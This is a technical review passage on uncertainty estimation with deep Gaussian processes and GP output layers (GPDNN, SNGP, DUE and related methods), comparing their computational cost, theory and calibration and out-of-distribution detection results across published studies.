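Bui and colleagues designed their method for regression, where DGPs clearly improved on single GPs. Their first classification experiments were less encouraging. On six small binary datasets, the best DGP improved the average test log likelihood over a single GP by at most 0.03, about one standard error on that dataset. On four multiclass datasets with 178 to 319 examples each, the improvement ranged from 0.01 to 0.08.

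They suggested two possible causes: the way they initialised the model, and the diagonal approximation at the last layer, which ignores correlations between the class scores. The diagonal approximation can't explain the binary results, because those models had one hidden layer and a single output, so there were no correlations between outputs to ignore. The gains were, if anything, larger on the multiclass tasks, where the approximation does discard something. Initialisation remains a possible cause, but a simpler one is that datasets this small and easy may leave little for a second layer to improve. Salimbeni and Deisenroth also found modest gains with sampling, which has no diagonal approximation. Their model, trained on 12,000 images to tell whether a rectangle is taller than it is wide, improved from 76.1% accuracy with one layer to 77.9% with four.

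### What each method costs per prediction

Evaluating one GP with M inducing points at one input takes on the order of M² operations. In a two-layer regression model like those of Jankowiak and colleagues, with five hidden units, one output and M = 300, the first layer requires five GP evaluations. The methods differ in how often they evaluate the second layer.

| Method | Stand-in for the uncertain hidden values | Deterministic? | GP evaluations |
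|---|---|---|---|
| Single GP | none needed | yes | 1 |
| Single GP with the kernel of Lu and colleagues | averaged out in the prior | yes | 1 |
| Moment matching (Bui and colleagues) | one Gaussian per layer | yes | 6 |
| DSPP (Jankowiak and colleagues) | 10 learned points | yes | 15 |
| Doubly stochastic variational inference (Salimbeni and Deisenroth) | 32 random draws | no | 37 |
| Posterior sampling (Havasi and colleagues) | 200 posterior samples | no | about 205 |

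The figure of 32 draws comes from Jankowiak and colleagues' evaluation of their DGP baselines. The last row assumes one path through the stack for each posterior sample. The sampling methods repeat every layer after the first for each draw, so the gap widens with more layers.

The deterministic pass may save somewhat less time than the ratio of 6 to 37 suggests. An ordinary evaluation computes 300 kernel values and then does matrix arithmetic, which modern hardware handles quickly. A moment-matched evaluation has to fill the 300 × 300 matrix Ψ with exponentials, separately for each test input. Random draws can also run in parallel.

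Training time also depends on the width of the hidden layers. Bui and colleagues mostly used one to three hidden units, and their maximum was five, in a test on organic molecules for solar cells. When Salimbeni and Deisenroth ran the same code with hidden layers as wide as the input, a three-layer model took too long to train to be practical. Their own method took 0.030 seconds per training step on a graphics processor with two layers and 0.069 seconds with five, while a single GP with 500 inducing points took 0.11 seconds.

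## How does a Gaussian process output layer give a neural network uncertainty in one pass?

If an ordinary neural network replaces the lower layers of a DGP, the GP output layer no longer receives uncertain inputs. The network maps an image x to a single feature vector h(x), and the GP predicts at that vector with the formulas for a single GP, so the model doesn't need sampling or moment matching to pass uncertainty between layers. However, the model has no uncertainty about the features themselves, so the GP's variance stays low when the network gives an unfamiliar image the features of a familiar one.

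### Why one GP on top of a network

A single GP on raw pixels generalises poorly on images, because pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar their content is. Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017), in *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness*, argue that even stacked GPs can't easily represent how complex images relate to one another, whereas a neural network can if it has enough data. They also cite an argument by Kendall and colleagues that the lower layers of an image network mostly detect edges and corners, so treating those layers as Bayesian may have little benefit.

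Reported accuracy on MNIST is also higher for a GP layer on a neural network than for sampled DGPs. Salimbeni and Deisenroth's sampled DGPs reached about 98.1%, while Zhao, Tuo and Tian (2026), in *SIKA-GP*, report 99.06% for a GP layer on a small convolutional network, which slides learned filters across the image.

This design is called deep kernel learning. The kernel is k(h(x), h(x′)), so with an RBF kernel of length scale l, the similarity of two images is exp(−|h(x) − h(x′)|²/(2l²)). The network's weights become parameters of the kernel, and gradient descent trains them together with the GP. An early version by Hinton and Salakhutdinov first trained a network without labels, then placed a GP on its features and fine-tuned the weights.

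A deep kernel gives the labels more influence over the variance. In GP regression with an ordinary kernel, the labels affect the variance only through a handful of constants, so they have little influence. A deep kernel can have millions of weights, all fitted to the labels, and those weights determine which images count as close to the training data.

### GPDNN: inducing points and a robust likelihood

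Bradshaw and colleagues call their model a GPDNN, short for GP hybrid deep network. It classifies an image in three steps:

1. A convolutional network computes the features h(x).
2. Each class has its own latent GP, which takes the whole feature vector as input. The inducing-point formulas give its latent value a mean μ_c and a variance s_c².
3. A likelihood called the robustmax turns the latent values into class probabilities.

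If f_c is the largest of the K latent values, the robustmax assigns class c the probability 1 − β, where β is a small constant. Every other class gets β/(K − 1). Only the order of the latent values matters, not the gaps between them. To predict, one therefore needs only the probability P_c that f_c is the largest. This looks like an integral over K dimensions, but for independent Gaussian latent values it reduces to one:

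P_c = ∫ N(f; μ_c, s_c²) ∏_{j≠c} Φ((f − μ_j)/s_j) df.

The product is the probability that all the other latent values fall below f. Gauss–Hermite quadrature can approximate the integral by evaluating the integrand at a fixed set of points, and the predicted probability of class c is then (1 − β)P_c + β(1 − P_c)/(K − 1). Training uses the same probabilities P_c, because the expected log likelihood of an example with label y is P_y log(1 − β) + (1 − P_y) log(β/(K − 1)). Neither training nor prediction requires sampling from the output distribution.

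With two classes, P_c has a closed form. Suppose the latent means are 2 and 0. If both variances are 0.1, the first class is almost certain to have the larger value. If both variances are 1, the probability drops to Φ(2/√2) = 0.92. Far from all inducing points in feature space, the means return to zero and the variances become equal, so every class has probability 1/K.

The robustmax also limits the effect of wrong labels. With ten classes and β = 0.001, a mislabelled image adds at most log 9,000 ≈ 9.1 to the loss, however confident the model is. Under a softmax, the loss keeps growing with the gap between the logits.

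Bradshaw and colleagues trained the model from scratch on MNIST, but could not do so on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For CIFAR-10, they first trained a 40-layer network with an ordinary softmax for 225 or 300 epochs (passes through the data), then replaced its top with the GP. On MNIST, linear and RBF kernels gave similar error rates, but the RBF kernel gave a better log likelihood. They suggest that the RBF model extrapolates less confidently and so is penalised less when it is wrong.

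### Feature collapse

Suppose each input has two coordinates, the class depends only on the first, and the second is near 0 in all the training data. A network can classify these data perfectly with the single feature h(x₁, x₂) = x₁. The input (1, 50) is far from all the training data, but it has the same feature value as (1, 0), so the GP gives both the same mean and variance. No choice of kernel or inference method in the last layer can distinguish the two inputs.

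This is called feature collapse. The usual training loss does little to prevent it, because the loss doesn't rise when the network discards information that doesn't help to separate the training classes.

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested a Gaussian process (GP) output layer on two-dimensional toy data with two classes of 500 points each. A GP applied directly to the coordinates had high variance wherever there were no data. When the GP was instead the output layer of a 12-layer network, uncertainty was still highest near the decision boundary, and a separate cluster of unfamiliar points got low uncertainty. After Liu and colleagues added a constraint on the hidden layers, the same architecture behaved much like the plain GP.

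The main figure from Liu and colleagues is somewhat flattering because it plots the variance of the logits for the GP-based models but a measure based on the predicted probability for MC dropout and ensembles. When they plotted the probability-based measure for every model, the decision boundary had a stronger influence.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, found feature collapse on images. They trained networks on MNIST digits mixed with deliberately ambiguous ones, then compared the networks' features for these digits and for pictures of clothing. The feature densities of digits and clothing overlapped in LeNet and VGG-16, two older architectures without constraints, but separated much better in a constrained residual network. Because the networks also differ in architecture, this comparison alone doesn't show whether the constraint caused the better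 separation.

### The two-sided Lipschitz condition

The constraint is meant to keep distances between features roughly in line with distances between inputs. Formally, there should be constants 0 < L₁ < L₂ such that, for any two inputs,

L₁ d(x, x′) ≤ |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ L₂ d(x, x′),

where d is a meaningful distance between inputs. The lower bound rules out feature collapse. The upper bound prevents a tiny change in the input from moving the features a long way, which is why Liu and colleagues connect it with adversarial robustness.

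Residual networks offer a convenient way to satisfy both bounds. Each block computes x + g(x), so it passes its input on and adds a correction. If g never stretches a distance by more than a factor α < 1, the triangle inequality gives

(1 − α)|x − x′| ≤ |(x + g(x)) − (x′ + g(x′))| ≤ (1 + α)|x − x′|.

The correction is too small to cancel the difference between two inputs. Over B blocks the constants become (1 − α)^B and (1 + α)^B.

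Spectral normalisation enforces the limit on g. If g consists of a weight matrix W followed by a ReLU, it can't stretch distances by a factor greater than the largest singular value of W. After each training step, a fast procedure called power iteration estimates that value, λ̂. If λ̂ exceeds a chosen cap c, the algorithm multiplies W by c/λ̂. With c below 1, every block satisfies the condition.

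The resulting guarantee is loose for deep networks. With α = 0.5 and 12 blocks, distances may shrink by a factor of 4,096 or grow by a factor of 130. The features of an unfamiliar input can therefore be very close to familiar ones without violating the condition, and the GP's variance would then be almost as low as under full collapse.

The experiments did not meet the proof's conditions. Liu and colleagues used c = 6 for their image classifier, a Wide ResNet, because a smaller cap reduced its accuracy, but a cap above 1 gives no lower bound. They point out that the procedure doesn't precisely control the singular values of a convolution, and that other parts of the network can rescale them, so the real stretching factor is unknown. For the language model BERT, they used c = 0.95, but only on one layer near the output. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so the image model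 may still preserve distances well enough, but only experiments can show whether it does.

The proof also assumes that the features have as many dimensions as the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, but the GP layer in the image experiments received only 128 features. Any continuous map from 3,072 dimensions to 128 must send some different inputs to the same features, so no positive L₁ can hold for every possible image. One might hold for natural photographs, which fill only a small part of pixel space, but an attacker can use images outside that part. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) accept in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, a longer version of the work, that strict preservation is impossible and probably undesirable, since too tight a cap pushes each block towards copying its input. They also cite Smith and colleagues, who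 found that spectrally normalised residual networks approximately preserve distances in the low-frequency part of an image. That finding is little evidence about fine-grained changes to individual pixels.

### SNGP: random features and a Laplace approximation

Liu and colleagues named their model the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP). It combines spectral normalisation with a GP output layer that needs no inducing points. Instead, it approximates the RBF kernel with D random Fourier features:

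φ(h) = √(2/D) cos(Wh + b).

The entries of W are random draws from a standard Gaussian, and those of b are uniform between 0 and 2π. Both then stay fixed. The inner product φ(h)ᵀφ(h′) is an average of terms 2 cos(w·h + b) cos(w·h′ + b), each of which equals cos(w·(h − h′)) plus a term that averages to zero over b. Averaging the cosine over Gaussian w gives exp(−|h − h′|²/2), the RBF kernel with length scale 1.

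With this approximation, the GP becomes a linear model. The logit for class k is φ(h)ᵀβ_k, where β_k is a vector of D weights with a standard Gaussian prior. Training has two parts:

1. Gradient descent trains the network and the output weights with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and spectral normalisation follows each step.
2. During the last epoch, the algorithm accumulates a D × D matrix for each class, Σ_k⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ pᵢₖ(1 − pᵢₖ) φᵢφᵢᵀ, where pᵢₖ is the predicted probability of class k for training example i. Inverting it gives Σ_k.

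The second part, a Laplace approximation, replaces the posterior over β_k with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, whose covariance comes from the curvature of the loss there. For a new input, one pass through the network gives φ, and the logit for class k has mean φᵀβ̂_k and variance φᵀΣ_kφ, both in closed form. With D = 1,024, a CIFAR-10 prediction took 6.25 milliseconds, compared with 3.91 for the plain network and 27.1 for MC dropout with ten passes.

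In the regression formulas, the variance doesn't depend on the observed values, but here it does, through the factor p(1 − p). An example with p = 0.5 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.99. Overfitting pushes probabilities toward 0 or 1, so it can leave the variance high even on the training data. Suppose 5,000 training images have almost the same random features. If the model gives each of them a probability of 0.99, the factors add up to 49.5 and the variance is about 0.02. If it overfits and gives each of them 0.9999, the factors add up to 0.5 and the variance is 0.67, not far below the prior variance of 1.

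The random features also introduce error. For two distant inputs, the exact kernel is essentially 0, but with 1,024 features the approximate kernel fluctuates by about 0.03. This error is harmless for a single pair of inputs but adds up over a large training set. If the training features span half of the 1,024 dimensions, a typical distant input keeps only about half of its prior variance. In a one-dimensional test, Liu and colleagues found that the random-feature GP tracked an exact GP closely, apart from small periodic ripples.

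The size of the variance depends on how Σ_k⁻¹ is computed and on the kernel amplitude. The 2020 experiments built Σ_k⁻¹ as a running average over small batches, which changes its scale. The 2022 version uses the exact sum and adds the amplitude, which multiplies the variance. Liu and colleagues recommend fitting the amplitude to a small held-out set by minimising the negative log likelihood. Changing the amplitude has little effect on which inputs rank as most uncertain, but it changes the predicted confidence.

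### From a logit and its variance to a probability

A Gaussian logit still has to become a probability. With two classes and a logit g with mean μ and variance v, the prediction is the average of sigmoid(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)) over the Gaussian. This average has no closed form, but the similar average of Φ does. The function Φ(g√(π/8)) has the same slope at zero as the sigmoid and stays close to it elsewhere. Substituting it, averaging exactly and converting back gives

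p ≈ sigmoid(μ/√(1 + πv/8)).

A logit of 4 with no variance gives a probability of 0.982. If the variance is 10, the mean-field correction divides the logit by √(1 + 10π/8) = 2.22, which leaves 1.80, and the probability falls to 0.858. Numerical integration gives about 0.865, so the correction is close but slightly underestimates the probability here.

In the same example, the average of ten random draws has a typical error of 0.076, more than ten times the error of the formula. Matching the formula would take over 1,000 draws. The 2020 experiments used ten draws, and the 2022 experiments used the correction, after Liu and colleagues found that the two performed similarly. Ten draws take little compute because they come from a Gaussian whose mean and variance are already known, with no further pass through the network. However, the same image can get slightly different probabilities each time.

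For more than two classes, the usual extension divides each logit by √(1 + πv/8), where v is that logit's variance, and then applies the softmax. If all classes have the same variance, every logit is divided by the same number, which lowers the model's confidence but can't change the predicted class. Accuracy, including accuracy under attack, then depends only on the logit means. A high variance helps against an attack only if a later step uses it, for example to reject uncertain inputs.

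The correction is also weaker than the example suggests unless the kernel amplitude is large. With a prior variance of 1, the variance at a distant input is at most 1, so the correction only reduces a logit of 4 to 3.39, which corresponds to a probability of 0.967. Most of the drop in confidence far from the data has to come from the mean, which an RBF kernel pulls towards zero. When all the logits are zero, the softmax gives every class the same probability.

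Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for wanting this behaviour. If labels outside the training domain could be anything, the prediction with the best worst-case score mixes the trained model's prediction with a uniform distribution, weighted by the probability that the input belongs to the domain. They conclude that distance awareness is necessary for good uncertainty estimates. However, the theorem shows only that the optimal prediction depends on the domain probability, and they link that probability to distance with an informal argument. The worst case can also be too pessimistic. If a model trained on trucks is given an image of a pickup truck, there is good reason to favour "truck" over a uniform prediction, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

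### DUE: a variational GP on constrained features

DUE, by van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021), combines the inducing points of a GPDNN with the constrained features of SNGP. A residual network with spectral normalisation computes the features h(x). A variational GP with inducing points in feature space gives each class a logit mean and variance. Training jointly adjusts the network and the GP to maximise the ELBO.

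The means and variances have closed forms, but the expected log likelihood under a softmax does not. The ELBO contains one such term for every training example, so a multiclass model of this kind must sample from the output Gaussian, or use a further approximation, during training as well as at prediction. SNGP avoids this in training because gradient descent fits only the logit means.

Inducing points and random features fail in different ways. Inducing points keep the exact kernel, but the result depends on where they are placed. In a one-dimensional test by Liu and colleagues, a variational GP did not return to its prior mean of zero away from the data, and its predictions there varied with the locations of the inducing points. They caution against judging variational GPs in general by this result, and note that more modern versions may fix the problem. They also consider such models to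 require too much computation for tasks with very many classes, such as ImageNet, although they developed a competing method.

### Cheaper GP layers

Zhao and colleagues reduce the number of operations needed to evaluate a GP with M inducing points from order M² to order log M. They give each feature its own one-dimensional GP and add up the results. The inducing points lie on a fixed, evenly spaced grid, and the kernel is the Laplace kernel exp(−θ|x − x′|), which is less smooth than the RBF. On such a grid, a set of mostly local bump functions can represent exactly the same GP as the inducing points, and only a few of these functions are nonzero at any given input. Nine are nonzero with 129 inducing points per feature, and twelve with 1,025.

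On CIFAR-10, an epoch of training took 17 seconds, compared with 47 for SVDKL, an earlier variational form of deep kernel learning. The GP layer still adds time. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, an epoch took 36 seconds with the GP layer and 9 without it, and the layer roughly doubled prediction time. In a comparison of kernels on the same dataset, switching from the RBF to the Laplace kernel lowered accuracy from 77.4% to 76.1%, and SIKA-GP, which also uses the Laplace kernel, reached 76.6%.

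Adding up one-dimensional GPs weakens distance awareness. If f(h₁, h₂) = f₁(h₁) + f₂(h₂) and there are noise-free observations at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), then the value at (1, 1) must equal f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) − f(0, 0). Its variance is therefore zero, although there are no data at that point. The model can thus assign zero variance to an unfamiliar combination of features when each feature is familiar individually. A GPDNN avoids this because its GP takes the whole feature vector as input.

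SIKA-GP's predictions are also stochastic, because it samples its output weights at prediction as well as in training. The image experiments use 20 draws per training step. Sampling is avoidable in principle for a single GP layer, because the logits are sums of Gaussian weights, so the logits' means and variances can be computed directly.

*Flow-Induced Diagonal Gaussian Processes* (Lin, Patane and colleagues, 2025) uses GP mathematics for a different purpose, to compress a Bayesian neural network. Its method, FiD-GP, keeps a small matrix of inducing weights for each layer and expands it into the full weight matrix using the formula for a GP's conditional mean. A normalising flow, an invertible network that reshapes a simple distribution into a more complicated one, lets the distribution over the inducing weights be non-Gaussian. The method cuts the number of parameters by about 51%, but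 it still samples weights and runs the network once for each sample.

FiD-GP has a single-pass score for detecting unfamiliar inputs. One forward and one backward pass give each layer's features and the gradient of the loss with respect to them, using the predicted label in place of the true one. The score measures how much of the product of features and gradients lies outside the space spanned by the inducing weights. Lin and colleagues prove that the score separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs if a certain inequality holds. They acknowledge that they can't prove the inequality, because the unfamiliar data are unknown during training, so they support it with measurements.

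### Where sampling remains

The phrase "without sampling" usually refers to the network pass. The models differ in what happens afterwards.

| Model | Logit means and variances | Class probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPDNN | closed form, from inducing points | one-dimensional quadrature |
| SNGP, 2020 experiments | closed form, from random features | 10 draws from the output Gaussian |
| SNGP, 2022 experiments | closed form, from random features | mean-field correction |
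| DUE | closed form, from inducing points | draws or a further approximation |
| SIKA-GP | not computed; the method draws output weights | average over the draws |
| FiD-GP | not computed; the method draws network weights | average over several network passes |

Only the GPDNN and the 2022 form of SNGP give the same probabilities every time by construction. SNGP still draws W and b at random once, before training, so two SNGP models trained on the same data can produce different variances for the same image.

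### Single-pass methods without a GP

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), an earlier method by van Amersfoort and colleagues, measures the distance from an input's features to a learned centre for each class, and penalises the network's gradients to prevent feature collapse. Liu and colleagues report that this penalty can make training unstable. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), by Mukhoti and colleagues, trains an ordinary softmax classifier with spectral normalisation. It then fits one Gaussian per class to the training features and treats low density under these Gaussians as epistemic uncertainty.

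In DDU, Mukhoti and colleagues found that a simple density over well-regularised features detects unfamiliar images better than SNGP does, which suggests that the constraint on the features matters more than the GP. They also object that SNGP and DUQ can't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. In DUQ, an ambiguous digit lies between two class centres and looks far from both, much like an image of something other than a digit. In SNGP, the mean-field correction merges the two kinds of uncertainty into one probability. Sampling the logits could in theory separate them, but that requires covariances between classes, which SNGP doesn't model.

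However, DDU takes its class probabilities from an unmodified softmax, so an unfamiliar image can still get a probability near 1, and the user has to check the density separately. A GP output layer can lower the class probability itself for such an image.

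## How well calibrated are these models on clean and shifted data?

A GP output layer can lower the class probability for an unfamiliar image, but experiments are needed to check whether it lowers the right probabilities by the right amount. Researchers compare confidence with accuracy on both ordinary and corrupted test data. They also test out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means checking whether uncertainty is higher for inputs from outside the training domain. None of the experiments below include inputs that an attacker has altered to make the model fail.

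### Stacked GPs on tabular data

*Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes* (van der Lende, Ferrao and Müller-Hof, 2025) compared a sampled DGP, a DSPP and a deep ensemble on two datasets. CASP is a regression task in which the model predicts a distance between 0 and 21 ångströms from nine properties of a protein structure. ESR is a classification task in which the model decides whether a one-second recording of brain activity shows an epileptic seizure. CASP has 45,730 examples and ESR has 11,500, of which a fifth served as test data. For regression, ECE compares the stated coverage of the prediction intervals with the share of true values that fall inside them.

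| Model | CASP: ECE | CASP: NLL | CASP: mean error (Å) | ESR: ECE | ESR: NLL | ESR: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGP, 10 random draws | 0.132 | 3.412 | 3.43 | 0.054 | 0.258 | 91.2% |
| DSPP, 8 learned points | 0.026 | 2.985 | 4.02 | 0.035 | 0.091 | 96.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.112 | 3.387 | 5.53 | 0.040 | 0.073 | 97.6% |

The DSPP was by far the best calibrated model on CASP. The DGP had the smallest average error there but was overconfident at almost every confidence level. Van der Lende and colleagues credit the learned points for the DSPP's better calibration. But the DSPP also has a different training objective, which rewards a large variance wherever errors are large, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two differences matters. On ESR, the DSPP and the ensemble differ in ECE by 0.005, which may be due to chance, since an accuracy near 97% measured on 2,300 recordings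 has a standard error of about 0.004.

The ensemble was a weak baseline on CASP. Its mean error was 5.53 ångströms, whereas always guessing the midpoint would give 5.25 if the true distances were spread evenly between 0 and 21.

In the second half of the study, van der Lende and colleagues perturbed the test inputs by adding noise, setting features to zero, rescaling them, shuffling values between examples and injecting outliers, each at several severities. On CASP, the ensemble's ECE stayed near 0.11 throughout. The DGP's rose the most, while the DSPP's rose slowly and remained the lowest at most severities. On ESR, the DSPP again had the lowest median ECE at most severities, but its results became more variable and its accuracy fell faster than the ensemble's.

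The abstract describes ensembles as more robust in both performance and calibration. The accuracy results on ESR support this, but most of the median ECE values do not. The ensemble's stability on CASP is weak evidence of robustness, because a model whose predictions barely depend on its inputs would be just as stable.

The study included neither a BNN nor MC dropout. Bui and colleagues compared their moment-matching DGP with BNNs in 2016, and the DGP did better on 7 of 11 regression datasets. For classifiers with a GP output layer, the usual Bayesian baseline is MC dropout, and the main image benchmarks don't include BNNs that learn a distribution over every weight.

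### SNGP against MC dropout and ensembles

Liu and colleagues published the most favourable results for a GP output layer. They trained a Wide ResNet-28-10, a 28-layer residual network with very wide layers, on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over ten training runs. MC dropout used ten passes, and the ensemble used ten networks. The corrupted test images had noise, blur and similar defects at five levels of severity.

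For OOD detection, the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5 here because familiar and unfamiliar images are equally common.

| Method | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted | NLL, clean | NLL, corrupted | OOD detection (AUPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.023 | 0.153 | 0.158 | 1.059 | 0.835 |
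| MC dropout | 0.021 | 0.116 | 0.173 | 1.152 | 0.832 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.010 | 0.087 | 0.114 | 0.815 | 0.888 |
| GP layer without spectral normalisation | 0.029 | 0.175 | 0.221 | 1.380 | 0.887 |
| SNGP | 0.018 | 0.090 | 0.138 | 0.935 | 0.905 |

SNGP did better than MC dropout on all five measures. On corrupted images, its ECE nearly matched the ensemble's, at about a sixth of the prediction time. The ensemble had a clearly better NLL, partly because it was also more accurate on those images (77.9% against 74.6%). When trained on CIFAR-100, SNGP had an ECE of 0.025 on clean images, compared with 0.021 for the ensemble and 0.050 for MC dropout. On corrupted images, SNGP had the lowest ECE at 0.117, compared with 0.138 for the ensemble and 0.202 for MC dropout.

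On CIFAR-10, combining spectral normalisation with a GP layer improved calibration, but neither did so alone. The GP layer alone made ECE and NLL worse than in the plain network, on both clean and corrupted images. Spectral normalisation alone also raised the ECE, to 0.025 on clean images and 0.178 on corrupted ones.

The pattern was stronger in a test with the language model BERT, which had to recognise what a user was asking for and detect requests outside its scope. The ECE was 0.024 for plain BERT, 0.075 with only the GP layer, 0.037 with only spectral normalisation, and 0.014 with both. The ensemble's ECE was 0.013. On CIFAR-100, however, the GP layer alone improved the ECE from 0.085 to 0.064.

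### Digits from another dataset

Bradshaw and colleagues tested a milder shift by training their GPDNN and a matching ordinary network on MNIST, then evaluating both on other sets of digits without retraining. On Semeion, a collection of scanned handwritten digits, the average log likelihood was −2.84 for the GPDNN and −9.61 for the ordinary network.

The difference is large, but both models did worse than uniform guessing, which gives every digit a probability of 10% and scores −2.30. The geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct label was about 6% for the GPDNN and 0.007% for the ordinary network. The GPDNN did worse than the ordinary network in some of the other comparisons in this transfer test.

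The better score on Semeion may be due partly to the robustmax, not only to the GP's variance. With β = 0.001, the robustmax keeps the log likelihood of any digit from falling below about −9.1, so a GPDNN could not have averaged −9.61 even if it had been confidently wrong about every digit. An ordinary network with a similar floor on its probabilities would be a useful control.

### A plain network with one extra constant

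Mukhoti and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with the same architecture and 25 training runs, but reported ECE after temperature scaling. This method divides all logits by a single constant T, chosen on held-out data, without changing the predicted class. With two classes and T = 2, a logit of 4 becomes 2, and the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.88.

The plain network then had an ECE of 0.0085, compared with 0.018 for SNGP and 0.0076 for an ensemble of five. SNGP's value is the same as in Liu and colleagues' table, but the plain network's is less than half its earlier value. SNGP's calibration advantage on clean CIFAR-10 images therefore disappeared once the baseline had one tuned constant. On CIFAR-100, SNGP was still slightly better calibrated than the plain network (0.043 against 0.046), and the ensemble was best at 0.033. All three values are higher than those Liu and colleagues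 reported for SNGP and their ensemble, so differences in training and measurement between the two papers can be larger than the differences between methods.

Ensembles also look better when compared with uncalibrated baselines. Gillis and Trappenberg cite studies in which the advantage of ensembles narrows once researchers control for calibration. They also warn that temperature scaling corrects confidence only on data like the held-out set, and that a scaled model can still make wrong predictions with high confidence under shift. Mukhoti and colleagues' result therefore doesn't undermine SNGP's good ECE on corrupted images.

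Their OOD detection results are a bigger problem for the GP. They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the unfamiliar images were house numbers from the SVHN dataset or photographs from CIFAR-100.

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
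|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.944 | 0.894 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 |
| DDU, no GP | 0.979 | 0.913 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.977 | 0.921 |

On SVHN, SNGP was no better than the plain network, and DDU, which only fits a Gaussian density to the features, did best. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, SNGP was worse than plain softmax at detecting images from Tiny-ImageNet, another photograph collection (0.789 against 0.815).

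Mukhoti and colleagues also tested whether the models' uncertainty scores distinguish unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones. They used the scores to select digits for labelling from a pool of 1,000 clear and 60,000 ambiguous ones. A model learns little from ambiguous digits, so a good epistemic score should be low for them. With 240 labelled digits, DDU reached 70% accuracy, while the plain softmax never exceeded about 50%. DDU also clearly outperformed SNGP, as one would expect if SNGP's single score mixes epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty.

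### Ranking errors under shift

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, asked whether single-pass uncertainty indicates when a model is wrong on shifted data. They called this calibration and measured it by how well uncertainty ranked wrong predictions above correct ones. They did not use ECE, because most of the methods they tested don't express uncertainty as a probability.

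A classifier can have low ECE without ranking its predictions well, and vice versa. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 images right. If it assigns 80% confidence to every image, its ECE is zero, but its confidence can't be used to identify the errors. If it assigns 99% to the correct predictions and 98% to the wrong ones, the ranking is perfect, but the ECE is about 0.19.

The experiments covered corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, as well as two street-scene datasets, Cityscapes-C and CARLA-C, for which the network labels every pixel. Cityscapes-C contains corrupted photographs, while CARLA-C comes from a driving simulator and varies the time of day and the rain. The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong from correct predictions.

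| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Cityscapes-C | CARLA-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| MC dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

SNGP ranked errors best among the single-pass methods that the study tested on all four datasets, but usually less well than MC dropout and ensembles. Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently outperforms the plain softmax, though it was very slightly behind on CARLA-C. DDU had the lowest score in the table on every dataset and was worse than chance on CARLA-C.

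They also varied the strength of the constraint on the features. If distance awareness produces good uncertainty estimates, a stronger constraint should improve them up to a point. They found no clear relationship of this kind for SNGP, DDU or DUQ, either in ranking errors or in detecting unfamiliar data. They suggest that the underlying measure, Euclidean distance between pixel values, is not very meaningful for images.

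This is reasonable evidence against treating the constraint as a way to adjust uncertainty, but the test was small. It used MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, with a simple network of three hidden layers. The lower bound on distances relies on residual connections, which Postels and colleagues list as a requirement of spectral normalisation, but they mention none when describing this network. If it had none, tightening the constraint would have limited how much the network stretched distances without preventing feature collapse.

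### Why the results disagree

DDU had the best detection scores of any single-pass method in one paper but ranked errors poorly in another, partly because the two tasks need different kinds of score. A detector should flag a blurred photograph of a horse because the image is unfamiliar, but a score that predicts errors should stay low if the classifier still recognises the horse. DDU's feature density measures only how unusual the image is, whereas SNGP's score comes from its class predictions, which are more closely related to whether the answer is right.

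Mukhoti and colleagues describe this conflict mathematically. A classifier is well calibrated when it maximises the probability of the labels given the features, and a density model is best when it maximises the probability of the features. A mixture with one Gaussian per class generally can't do both. Postels and colleagues evaluated only DDU's density, not the softmax that supplies its class probabilities.

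The different tasks can't fully explain the disagreement, because the papers also disagree on identical tasks. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, DDU's AUROC for detecting SVHN was 0.979 in its original paper and 0.663 in the experiments of Postels and colleagues. The two papers used different networks, which matters because a density over features is limited by the quality of those features. Mukhoti and colleagues used a Wide ResNet with 96% accuracy and small changes that make its features more sensitive to the input. For their DDU model, Postels and colleagues used a standard ResNet with 88% accuracy.

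The choice of uncertainty score also matters. For detection, Liu and colleagues did not use the predicted probabilities directly. They used the Dempster–Shafer score, which for K classes with logits g₁, …, g_K is

u = K / (K + Σ exp(g_k)).

The Dempster–Shafer score can separate an ambiguous familiar image, which has large logits for two classes, from an image far from the data, where the GP pulls all logits towards zero. With two classes, logits of (8, 8) and (0, 0) both give probabilities of 50% and so have the same entropy, but their Dempster–Shafer scores are 0.0003 and 0.5. Mukhoti and colleagues scored SNGP by the entropy of its averaged probabilities, which discards this difference. Their use of entropy may explain some of SNGP's weaker detection in their experiments.

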